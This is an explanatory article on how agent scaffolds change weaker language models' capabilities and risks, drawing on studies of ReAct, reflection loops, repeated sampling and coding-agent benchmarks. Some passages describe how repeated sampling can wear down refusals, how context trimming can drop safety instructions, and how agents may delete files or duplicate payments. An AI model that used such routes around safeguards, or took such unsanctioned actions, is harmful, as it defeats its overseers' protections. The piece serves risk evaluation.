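# Does scaffolding weaker AI models change their risk as much as their capability?

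## What scaffolding is and what counts as a risk profile

A scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around a language model that controls which text the model receives, which tools it can use, what happens to its output and when the work stops. A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. Everything else an AI product does, such as browsing or running programs, depends on other software. METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, built scaffolds that let a model choose repeatedly between using a tool and taking a step of reasoning. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses the word to mean the software that operates an agent, including its prompts and tools. An agent, in this usage, is a model and a scaffold working through a task in many steps.

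A scaffold can help a weaker model complete tasks that it fails when it answers directly, without retraining. The same scaffold may or may not raise the potential for harm by a similar amount.

### One question, handled six ways

Suppose a user wants to know how many people per square kilometre live in Iceland, by the latest official count. The answer is the population, which changes every year, divided by the country's area.

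A **bare model** is a trained model that answers the prompt without a scaffold. It takes the population figure from its training data, so the figure may be years old, and it does the division without a calculator. The reply may still be right, but nothing outside the model checks it for errors.

The basic agent loop comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). The model writes a thought, such as that it needs the current population, then an action, such as a search. The scaffold runs the search and adds the result to the text, and the model continues until it issues an action that ends the task. In the paper's question-answering tests, the model had only three actions: search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on it, and finish with an answer. In the Iceland example, a **ReAct** loop supplies the current population and, if the model has a calculator, an exact division.

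Scaffolding can also change the kinds of errors a system makes while barely changing its score. Yao and colleagues labelled 200 transcripts by hand, half from ReAct and half from a method in which the model reasons step by step but cannot act. Invented facts or reasoning made up 56% of the failures without actions and none of the failures with ReAct. Other reasoning errors, including getting stuck in a repeated step, rose from 16% of failures without actions to 47% with ReAct, and useless search results caused another 23% of ReAct's failures. Accuracy was slightly lower with ReAct, at 27.4% against 29.4%.

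A **reflection loop** adds a critic, which is a second call, to the same model or a different one, that reviews the draft before the model revises it. For Iceland, the critic might notice that the area is in square miles. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) proposed a version in which an actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a third step turns the score and the transcript into a short written lesson. The scaffold keeps the last few lessons and shows them to the actor on its next try, whereas a plain retry would start from nothing. Shinn, Berman and colleagues tested it with GPT-3 on 134 household tasks in a text-based game. The evaluator was a crude rule that made the agent reflect and start again if it kept repeating an action with the same result or had used more than 30 actions. With the lessons, the agent completed 130 of the tasks over repeated trials,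 while ReAct alone stopped improving after six or seven trials.

How well the loop works depends heavily on the evaluator. In their question-answering tests, Shinn and colleagues checked every attempt against the answer key and told the loop whether it had succeeded. A user who doesn't already know the answer can't do this. METR left such methods out of its comparison because its tasks gave no feedback between submissions. Without a key, the evaluator has to rely on the model's own judgement or on tools. The survey *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes one method, CRITIC, that accepts a revision only after checking it with a search engine or a code interpreter.

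A **planner followed by an executor** separates planning from acting. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested a version in which the model first writes a plan without access to tools, such as "find the population, find the area, divide." The plan then goes into a fresh prompt, and the model carries it out with tools. This keeps the work in order, but a plan written before any search may rest on a wrong guess. The paper also tested a three-role design, Planner-Actor-Rater, in which a rater reviews progress and either asks for revision or declares the task complete. GAIA is a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) made up of assistant tasks much like the Iceland question, with web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning.

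A **map-reduce scaffold** splits a task into parts, has separate model calls ("workers") answer them, and merges the answers. To calculate Iceland's population density, one worker finds the population, another finds the area, and a final call divides the first by the second. The workers can run at the same time, and the scaffold can cover more material than fits into one call. But each worker sees only what the splitting step passes on. If that step drops the words "latest official count" from the task, a worker may return a ten-year-old estimate, and the final call has no way to detect this. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports a similar loss in a map-reduce scaffold that usually dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions before the workers saw them.

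Finally, a scaffold can make **repeated attempts with a verifier**, running the task many times and using a program, model or other signal to identify which attempts succeeded. There is no easy way to check answers to the Iceland question. The scaffold could take the most common answer, but this helps only if the attempts do not share a mistake. For programming tasks, the scaffold can run a test suite on each candidate program and reject the ones that fail. The next section covers how fast the odds of success improve with more attempts.

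### Where scaffolding ends and training begins

Scaffolding doesn't change a model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training. Fine-tuning changes them by training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Training for reasoning also changes them, by rewarding a model for correct results until it works through problems at length before answering. A model trained this way may recheck the Iceland division without a scaffold prompting it to. A clean test of a scaffold therefore holds both the weights and the reasoning setting fixed. Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off.

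In practice, techniques that start in the scaffolding software are later trained into the model's weights. When Yao and colleagues tried ReAct on smaller models, with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, it did worst of four prompting methods because the models could not pick up the format from a few examples. After fine-tuning on 3,000 successful transcripts, it did best of the four, and the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter one. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) does something similar for reflection by training a model on examples of recovery from tool failures, with the instructions that produced the recovery removed. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) points out that reinforcement learning, the reward-based training just described, made models better at using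 extra computation when they are run (inference compute). A 2026 model without a scaffold therefore already has some of the abilities that a scaffold had to supply in 2023, and the measured effect of adding a scaffold depends on how much of what it supplies the model has already learned in training.

The phrase "base model" is also ambiguous. It can mean a model that has been through pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, but has not yet been trained to follow instructions, such as METR's "gpt-4-base". Goemans and colleagues use it for whatever model lies underneath a larger system. In METR's tests, gpt-4-base succeeded on about 5% of tasks, while a released version of GPT-4 in the same simple scaffold succeeded on about 30%. The term "bare model" avoids the ambiguity because it means a fully trained model without a scaffold.

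### What makes a model "weaker"

A weaker model is one that scores below current frontier models when tested without a scaffold. Some researchers choose weaker models by training compute, the number of operations used in training. Others use an older model or a cheaper one from the same company, as Starace did with Anthropic's Haiku and Sonnet alongside the larger Opus. Still others use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware.

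These senses overlap but are not the same. A recent small model can outscore an older one that took more compute to train, and some open-weight models are very large. A law based on the number of training operations concerns the first sense, while a worry about criminals running models at home concerns open weights, so a result for one kind of weaker model may not apply to another. Which models count as weak also changes over time. GPT-4 was the strong model in METR's 2024 experiments but would be a weak one now.

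### Three parts of a risk profile

"Risk" covers several things that a scaffold can affect separately. A **dangerous capability** is an ability that would materially help someone cause serious harm, such as finding exploitable flaws in software. A **failure mode** is a way the system behaves badly without anyone asking it to, such as bias, flattery, cheating on a task, or harmful use of a tool. **Access** is who can obtain the system and at what cost.

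The distinction between the first two follows Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, which separates skills (what a model can do) from propensities (what it tends to do). The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an evidence review for policymakers with contributions from 96 experts, similarly separates malicious use from malfunctions. It has another class for risks to society at large and discusses open-weight release separately.

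With other tools, the loop that looks up Iceland's population can search a company's code for weaknesses, which is a capability. If it deletes a file it was only supposed to read, that is a failure mode. Access can change while both stay the same, for instance when someone publishes the scaffold's code. Goemans and colleagues note that once a scaffold's design is known, it spreads freely, unlike a proprietary model. Building and running an elaborate scaffold still takes expertise and inference compute.

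### Comparing two changes

Testing whether scaffolding raises risk as much as capability means comparing two differences for the same model and scaffold. The first is the model's score on useful tasks with the scaffold minus its score without it. The second is the same difference on a test of danger or misconduct. The comparison needs all four scores, because the two scaffolded scores alone don't show how much of the danger was present without the scaffold.

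Researchers usually state such differences in percentage points. METR's improvements to its GPT-4 agent raised its success rate from 30% to 38%, a gain of 8 percentage points, or about 27% in relative terms. A change of 8 points on a programming test is not equivalent to a change of 8 points on a test of bias, so saying that capability and risk changed "by a similar amount" is only a rough judgement.

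Few studies make all four measurements. Starace recorded accuracy, cost and the course of each attempt, but did not measure harm. Gringras observes that safety benchmarks mostly test bare models, although companies deploy those models inside scaffolds. That study is unusual because it safety-tested the same models with and without scaffolds.

Scaffolds also matter to risk assessment because evaluators use them for **elicitation**, the effort to bring out the most a model can do. Techniques in the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* include better prompts, tools, choosing the best of several responses, agent scaffolds, and copies of a model that criticise each other. The **elicitation gap** is the difference between the measured score and the score better elicitation would have produced. Evaluators can't measure this gap at the time because they don't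 know what the best possible elicitation would achieve. According to *The Elicitation Game*, people have sometimes drawn out hidden abilities long after a model's release.

METR's (2024) guidelines for evaluators separate "spurious" failures from "real" ones. A bug that cuts off the task instructions causes a spurious failure, which the evaluator should fix. If the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept, the failure may be real. METR counts ethical refusals as spurious because a little fine-tuning would probably remove them. That makes sense when testing what a thief could do with a stolen model. But when testing how the model behaves, refusing may be the correct response, so the same refusal can count as a failure on the capability side of the comparison and a success on the risk side.

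### The idea in 2023

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) is an early systematic review of "post-training enhancements". It sorts them into five groups: tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. The category is broader than scaffolding, since many of the techniques change the model's weights.

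"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" compares enhancements by their compute-equivalent gain. This is *C′*/*C*, where *C* is the compute used to train the enhanced model and *C′* is the estimated training compute a model without the enhancement would need to reach the same score. In one case, a verifier picked the best of 100 candidate answers to mathematical word problems, and a 6-billion-parameter model with the verifier beat a 175-billion-parameter model without it. The larger model had taken about 26 times the compute to train, so the gain was above 26. The paper has less evidence on scaffolds in the narrow sense. Its main case is a tree-searching agent called LATS, which let GPT-3.5 outscore GPT-4 with basic prompting on a set of programming problems. The paper estimates a gain above 10 for LATS, which used about 80 times the inference compute.

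Most of the enhancements scored above 5. The estimates are rough, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledged, because they ran no experiments and relied on papers whose authors had reason to pick flattering tests. The measure is meaningless for many agents, because no amount of training compute lets a bare model browse the web. The team also found that larger models often gained more than smaller ones, which counts against the simple view that scaffolds narrow the gap between them.

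They argued that enhancements could make a model more dangerous, but they did not measure this. An enhancement might make a model more capable in general, including at illicit tasks, or might improve one hazardous skill, as when researchers connected GPT-4 to laboratory robots for chemical synthesis. They advised developers to treat a dangerous-capability score as a lower bound and to start protective measures early, leaving a "safety buffer", because many people could afford such enhancements.

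METR's experiments three months later suggested a more modest effect. The 8-point gain was not statistically significant and was about a third of what OpenAI's further training had added to GPT-4, though METR's tasks did not specifically test for danger. *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, which adopted the compute-equivalent gain, judged the existing data insufficient and called for direct tests on benchmarks relevant to dangerous capabilities. The controlled measurements of 2025 and 2026, discussed in later sections, partly supply those tests.

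## Why ability and risk could rise at different rates

A scaffold can change how many times a model attempts a task, how many steps it takes and how much its work is checked. Simple probability shows why these changes could raise ability and risk by different amounts. The worked examples below use invented numbers and assume that attempts and steps are independent, which they rarely are in practice.

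### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and a verifier accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one. The probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. If *p* is 5%, 50 attempts give about a 92% chance of success. If *p* is 0.1%, 50 attempts give about a 5% chance, and reaching 92% takes roughly 2,500 attempts. If *p* is zero, retrying never works.

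An average score doesn't show which of these situations a model is in. If a model scores 5% on a benchmark because it has a 5% chance on every task, 50 attempts at each task raise its score to 92%. If it always solves one task in 20 and never solves the others, its score stays at 5%.

Without a verifier, the scaffold has to choose an answer some other way, and choosing at random does no better than a single attempt. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, describes problems where the right answer appears in 1% of samples or fewer. Taking more samples makes it more likely that the right answer is among them, but the user still has to find it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for a voting rule that keeps sampling until one answer leads by *k* votes. If the right answer has probability *p* and a single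 wrong answer takes the rest, the right one wins with probability *p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ). If the required lead is five votes, a 60% chance per vote becomes 88%, while a 40% chance becomes 12%.

Most real verifiers sit somewhere between perfect and absent. Say a verifier accepts every right answer but also lets through a share *f* of the wrong ones, and the scaffold returns the first answer that passes. That answer is right with probability *p* / (*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)). The number of attempts does not appear in this formula, so a bigger budget can't improve the quality of what gets through. With *f* at 5%, the chance of ending up with a right answer looks like this:

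| Chance per attempt | 50 attempts, perfect verifier | 50 attempts, faulty verifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | over 99% | 95% |
| 5% | 92% | 51% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2% |

In the bottom row, the faulty verifier also passes a wrong answer 91% of the time. Someone using that scaffold would nearly always receive an answer, and nearly all of those answers would be wrong.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found this ceiling in practice. They let models retry Python problems until a program passed the ordinary tests, then ran the accepted programs on a larger set of hidden tests. Weaker models' accepted programs failed the hidden tests more often, and many of those models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. The researchers suspect this is because weaker models understand the problems less well. But the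 formula gives the same pattern even when the verifier accepts an equal share of every model's wrong answers.

Retrying can also make things worse. When Stroebl and colleagues assumed that accepting a wrong program does four times as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared. Easy problems get an accepted answer within a try or two, so the ones still being retried are mostly hard. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, they estimated that 42% of problems were hard. Their estimates imply that after one rejection, the chance that a problem is hard rises to 83%, and only 37% of accepted answers to hard problems are right.

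None of these formulas has a term for whether the task is harmful. This suggests that a scaffold should raise dangerous ability about as much as ordinary ability of the same kind when an attacker can easily check success. Software exploits are the clearest case, because the attacker can run one and see whether it works. A novice with a plausible but wrong laboratory protocol can test it only by doing the laboratory work. Refusals do not necessarily prevent this increase in dangerous ability. If a model complies with a harmful request 5% of the time, 50 independent tries have a 92% chance of producing at least one compliant answer.

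### Long tasks

If a task needs *n* steps in a row to go right, and each succeeds with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 95% per step, a 32-step task succeeds about 19% of the time. A scaffold that catches and repairs four errors in five raises the success rate to 99% per step and about 72% for the whole task.

The same scaffold raises a stronger model's success rate per step from 99% to 99.8%. On the 32-step task, this takes the stronger model from 72% to 94%, a smaller gain than the weaker model's. On a 200-step task, the weaker model goes from almost nothing to 13%, while the stronger one goes from 13% to 67%. So the same scaffold can narrow the gap between two models on short tasks and widen it on long ones. This may partly explain why Davidson and colleagues found that larger models often gained more from enhancements.

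Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate that a model with a success rate of *p* per step can finish tasks of up to ln(*s*) / ln(*p*) steps with an overall success rate of *s*. For an overall success rate of 50%, that is about 14 steps at 95% per step and 69 at 99%. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same idea to agents, measuring task length by how long a person would take. If the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, the length an agent can manage 80% of the time is about a third of the length it can manage half the time.

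In real runs, the risk of failure often doesn't stay constant. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived, a task designed to need no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best in the main comparison, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. When the researchers planted errors in a model's earlier answers, it made more errors later. Larger models had the same problem, while models trained to reason before answering largely avoided it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, accordingly treats independent errors as a useful starting assumption, not a confirmed law. It describes runs as tending either to go fine or to fail completely.

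*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a slightly richer model that allows for recovery from errors. A run can be clean, contaminated by an error, or beyond repair. In the paper's illustration, a clean run has a 3% chance of contamination at each step, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance per step of irreversible failure. If contaminated runs cannot recover, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If they have a 25% chance of recovery at each step, about 60% survive.

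That kind of recovery is hard to get. Wang and colleagues also had Claude, Anthropic's model, annotate 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample included only failures, so it can't show how often agents recover, but it suggests that a scaffold can give a model the right information without the error being corrected.

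Errors are much easier to control when people can split a task into very small steps. Meyerson and colleagues used relatively small models without special reasoning training to solve a 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes more than a million moves. Each call chose one move, and calls voted until one choice led by a set number of votes. By their formula, if each vote is right 99% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of finishing without an error, and requiring a lead of four gives 99%. Sinha and colleagues, by contrast, found that combining parallel outputs did not reproduce the advantage of a larger model. One likely reason for the difference is that Meyerson's calls were given only the information needed for the current move, so earlier mistakes could not mislead them. The researchers also supplied the steps of a known solution method, which few dangerous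 projects have.

### More actions, more chances of harm

The formula for repeated success also applies to harm. If an agent has a probability *h* of doing something harmful with each action, the chance of at least one harmful act in *n* actions is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ. If *h* is 0.1%, the chance over 200 actions is about 18%. A scaffold that lets a model take more actions therefore raises the chance of harm without making the model more inclined to do it.

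When a scaffold retries a task, one good attempt is enough for success, but the harm from all the attempts adds up. A verifier that discards 49 bad attempts and keeps the good one can't take back an email that a bad attempt sent. Fifty attempts of 200 actions each make 10,000 actions, so if each action has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, the expected number of harmful acts is ten. This may not matter in a sealed test environment, but on a company's live systems, retries increase the damage along with the success rate.

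Some harms arise only because the scaffold retries actions, so a bare model that only answers questions can't cause them. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark, UndoBench, in which a simple retry after a lost confirmation repeated the external action in 53% of trials. If that action were a payment, the retry would send it twice.

Failures should increase with the number of actions an agent takes, at least where each action creates a new chance of harm. Measured harm per task could then rise sharply even if harm per action stays the same. This doesn't hold if harm arises only in a few specific situations. For example, an agent that misbehaves only when it finds a password is no more dangerous after 200 harmless file reads than after 20.

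Scaffolds can also change *h*. Many shorten an agent's history when it grows too long, and *The Horizon Gap* warns that the shortened version can lose safety instructions from the start of the run, because they may not seem relevant until the agent breaks one. By contrast, a filter that blocks nine in ten harmful actions would cut the risk over 200 actions from 18% to about 2%.

### Critics and split tasks

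Adding a critic can lead a model to fix wrong answers, but also to change right ones. Suppose a model's first draft is right 80% of the time, and a critic flags 60% of wrong drafts and 10% of right ones. If revision corrects half of the flagged wrong drafts and introduces errors into half of the flagged right ones, accuracy rises from 80% to 82%. If the critic flags 20% of right drafts instead, accuracy falls to 78%.

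The same critic can help one model and hurt another. With the original 10% rate of false objections, a model whose drafts are right 90% of the time drops to 88.5%, because it has fewer wrong drafts to repair and more right ones to spoil than a model that starts lower. The same arithmetic applies to safe and unsafe drafts. In the research that Wang and colleagues review, models that corrected themselves without outside information sometimes failed to improve or got worse, while feedback or independent questions helped. The effect also depends on what the critic checks, since one that checks only for completeness may object to a proper refusal.

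Splitting a task also has mixed effects. It kept errors from spreading in the Towers of Hanoi experiment, but the map-reduce scaffold in Gringras's study lost information that the workers needed. The arrangement of agents can matter a great deal too. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment with 29,000 runs in which researchers corrupted messages between agents. A flat arrangement, which left other routes for the information, kept a 53% success rate, while chains and hierarchies kept about 3%. A critic or a split task could therefore increase or reduce failures, and an evaluator can't tell which just from knowing that a system has one.

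### Trading inference compute for training compute

Retries, critics and long chains of steps all use more inference compute, which can partly make up for less training. In Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, Villalobos and Atkinson expect, as a rule of thumb, that a technique will save about one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) of training compute in exchange for somewhat more than one order of magnitude of inference compute.

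How much training can be replaced by repeated sampling depends on how easily someone can check the answers. When checking is easy, repeated sampling can replace up to three orders of magnitude of training, but this requires six orders (a million times) more inference. When checking is hard, it replaces one order and requires about 1.45 orders more inference. Easy checking therefore extends the exchange without improving its rate. A possible reason, based on the retry formulas, is that an answer with probability *p* takes about 1/*p* attempts to appear. A perfect verifier still works when *p* is tiny, but one that passes 5% of wrong answers becomes nearly useless once *p* falls far below 5%.

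Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, uses the same estimates to equate ten times the inference compute with three to ten times the pretraining compute, so his figure isn't independent support. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) provides a newer check. Leading models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while those trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla calls this 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the token counts differ by a factor of about 14, which is about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Either number fits the older estimate. The comparison is loose because it pools different models and counts tokens rather than compute, and a token from a small model usually takes less compute than one from a large model.

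Inference compute can substitute for training compute only within a limited range, which Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many* says is usually a few orders of magnitude. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, gains level off as token use grows, and models with more training score higher at every token budget. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) adds that further reinforcement learning can enable a model to do tasks it previously could not do with any amount of inference compute. In the retry model, this corresponds to training that raises *p* from zero.

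A company pays the inference bill for every user, so it has reason to spend more on training and less on each answer. An attacker who wants the answer to one dangerous question can spend thousands of times the normal amount on it.

### Does the underlying model still set the limit?

Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind or the Centre for the Governance of AI, describe three kinds of improvement that don't come from a better underlying model. Inference gain comes from more compute when the model runs. Systems gain comes from tools, prompts, multi-agent scaffolds and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. Asset gain comes from resources the developer and its testers don't have, such as classified data or specialised hardware.

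These kinds of gain often occur together. A scaffold that runs 50 attempts provides systems gain through its code and inference gain through the attempts. In the worked models, inference gain mostly increases *k*, and systems gain improves the verifier or the reliability of each step. Asset gain can raise *p* from zero by supplying a missing fact. This kind of gain is also the hardest for outsiders to estimate and the least widely available, because few people hold such assets.

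Goemans and colleagues address the objection that the underlying model still limits what scaffolding and extra inference can achieve. Many of the best-known successes used models at or near the frontier. One was Google's Big Sleep, which gave a model a code browser and a debugger and became the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw. They reply that as accessible systems become more capable, more people become able to cause serious harm, even if the most capable systems remain at the frontier.

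The objection is right that there is a ceiling, because retrying can't help a model with no chance of success, and a faulty verifier limits what a weak model can reach. Goemans and colleagues expect complex scaffolds to help stronger models more. The point about showcases is less convincing, because people who want an impressive result tend to start with the best model they have. Goemans and colleagues also cite a counterexample, a method of combining many answers that let a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model match o3-mini, a larger OpenAI reasoning model from earlier the same year. Together with the Hanoi result, this shows that scaffolded small models can perform well above their normal level on some well-defined tasks, but not that they can do so on dangerous ones.

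Some harms also don't depend on the ceiling. If an attack becomes worth trying at a 50% chance of success, a model that succeeds 5% of the time can reach that chance in 14 attempts with a perfect verifier. The victim suffers the same harm even if a frontier model would have needed only one attempt. To that extent the reply succeeds, and the concern shifts from what the best system can do to who can obtain a system that is good enough.

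But the reply doesn't show how much of the rise in the floor comes from scaffolds. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of five to ten each year, and attributes this to better-trained small models, more efficient software and cheaper chips. Most of that decline would happen even if nobody improved scaffolds. The level of capability needed to do harm can also rise, for instance if defenders use frontier models to fix software flaws before weaker models can find them.

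The reply is most persuasive for harms that require only a few successes. Ord notes that heavy reliance on inference makes a stolen or open-weight model less attractive to anyone who wants to run it at scale, because they must pay for that inference with every use. But it also means more models might be good enough for someone who needs high performance on only a few tasks, such as finding information for a chemical or biological weapon.

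## Experiments that change the scaffold and keep the model

If the same model does the same tasks in two scaffolds, any difference in its scores beyond chance comes from the scaffold. Repeating the test with a stronger and a weaker model shows which one gains more. Researchers published several such experiments in 2026. These experiments mostly used ordinary office and programming tasks, so they measure scaffolding's effect on capability but not on risk.

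The differences in these experiments range from almost zero to 28 percentage points. Many are gaps between a model's best and worst scaffold, so a large gap can mean that one scaffold helped the model or that another hurt it. For weaker models, the gap was often due to a scaffold that hurt.

### Three scaffolds on GAIA

Starace compared ReAct, the Planner-Actor-Rater design, and the planner followed by an executor on the two easier levels of GAIA. The models were Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 (from weakest to strongest), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each model was to attempt 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions three times each in every scaffold, for a total of 6,255 runs. Before collecting the data, Starace publicly registered the study's predictions, including that stronger models would be less sensitive to the choice of scaffold.

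At Level 1, this prediction looks roughly right. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 23 points for Haiku, 13 for Opus, 7 for Sonnet, 6 for Gemini and 4 for GPT-5.5. But Haiku didn't gain anything from the more elaborate scaffolds. It scored 46% with both ReAct and Planner-Actor-Rater, and 23% when it had to write a full plan before using any tools. A weaker model probably writes worse plans, and the prompt required the executor to follow the plan regardless.

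At Level 2, a software fault complicates the results. Partway through the experiment, Anthropic's service began to return an error code that its own programming library could not read. The fault affected 314 runs, all of them with Anthropic models in the two more elaborate scaffolds. Starace analysed the data both with these runs left out and with them counted as wrong. The accuracy figures below leave them out:

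| Model, Level 2 | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner, then executor | Gap in points | Gap if faulty runs count as wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26 | 20 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22 | 10 |
| Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 | 6 |

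Excluding the faulty runs, Opus had the largest gap of all, and the prediction failed. Counting those runs as wrong halves the gap, but it is doubtful that all of them would have failed without the fault. It is also doubtful that they would have gone as well as the others, because the fault arose after the software had trimmed old web addresses from a long transcript, and long transcripts tend to come from hard questions. The true gap for Opus is probably between 14 and 28 points.

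Switching from ReAct to Planner-Actor-Rater improved all five models at Level 2, so it is the best test of which models gain more. Excluding the faulty runs, the gains were 19 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus. Counting those runs as wrong, the gains were 11, 10 and 14, and Starace's regression showed no detectable difference between Haiku and Opus. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that weaker models gain more, but only weak evidence that they gain less.

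A more serious problem with the 28 points is that ReAct ran with different tools from the other two scaffolds. It had a web browser that the model operated itself, while the others had a search tool and a text editor. Any comparison with ReAct therefore reflects the difference in tools as well as the loop. Planner-Actor-Rater and the planner-executor design shared tools, and between them Opus's Level 2 score differed by 1 point and Haiku's by 26. In this comparison, the cleanest in the study, Haiku, the weakest model, was the most sensitive after all, because the planner-executor design lowered its score.

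The results may not carry over fully to models with reasoning turned on, because a separate planning step may add less to a model that already plans while it reasons. Starace had planned to use the models' reasoning modes but turned them off to control costs. Missing data also limits how far the results carry over. Only 5,907 of the planned runs finished without an error, and all the incomplete sets involved Anthropic models, the only family with a clear range from weak to strong.

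The scaffolds changed the models' behavior as well as their scores. At Level 2, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, against about 9 for Planner-Actor-Rater and 6 for the planner-executor design. Attempts that included a tool error still ended in a correct answer 38% of the time with ReAct and 57% with Planner-Actor-Rater. This fits the earlier point that recovery from errors matters on long tasks, though the different tools may explain some of the difference.

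### Coding agents

Older coding results suggest that scaffolds can greatly improve a weaker model's scores. Many of these results use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source software projects. The agent has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. According to Starace, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) reported 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected published scores for the same model, which range from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold. For the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range is only 73.2% to 77.6%.

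Scaffolds may well matter less to newer models on this benchmark. But different teams produced these scores under different conditions, and a model that already solves three-quarters of the tasks has less room to improve. Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds changes SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model. It also says scaffolds matter most for weaker models. The two figures are consistent with this, but they are maximums for only two models.

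Vats and Golev (2026) tested two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks for *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% to 50% of the tasks, depending on the scaffold, and MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% to 46%. The lower-scoring model had the larger gap between scaffolds, but 8 points is only four tasks, and the result is on the edge of statistical significance.

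The difference in token use was much larger, with the scaffold OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. The scaffolds also failed in different ways, and the pattern was similar for both models. With Goose, a stuck model usually stopped without submitting a wrong solution. With OpenHands-SDK, 14 of 100 runs ended in a plausible but wrong solution. OpenCode's failures included more runs that hit the time limit or stalled. So two scaffolds with nearly the same score can require different kinds of supervision.

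In February 2026, METR tested whether its own general-purpose scaffolds were limiting models' performance by comparing them with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models. It found no statistically significant difference in time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes half the time. When METR resampled its data many times, Claude Code beat METR's ReAct scaffold in 50.7% of the resamples for Claude Opus 4.5. For GPT-5, Codex beat METR's Triframe scaffold, in which several copies of the model propose and rate each action, in 14.5%.

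METR attributes this result to its tests leaving the agent to work alone, whereas people normally use these products interactively. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering to do more, although there was no user to respond. METR also acknowledges that its adapted versions of the products were rough and that a model trained specifically for Codex might do better in it. Both models were strong, so the test doesn't show whether a weaker model would benefit more.

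None of these comparisons measured how much scores vary when the same scaffold is rerun. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) did so by repeating many of its runs unchanged. It tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold with a single command-line tool. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold flipped the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Rerunning the same scaffold also flipped 13%, while changing the model flipped 26%.

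Liu and Han also ran four of the models on 445 other tasks from the benchmark. In eight of twelve comparisons between two scaffolds, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points. The other four all involved OpenCode running one of two fairly small Qwen models. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds, and part of the cause seems to be how OpenCode handled responses that reached the length limit. Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. Reaching the limit ended 34 OpenCode runs, and 33 of them failed.

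The scores of Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model, varied by no more than about 2 points across the three scaffolds. The scaffold made more difference to the weaker Qwen models, but they did worse in a feature-rich scaffold than in a minimal one. The effect reversed with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hard tasks but less than 2 points higher on the larger set.

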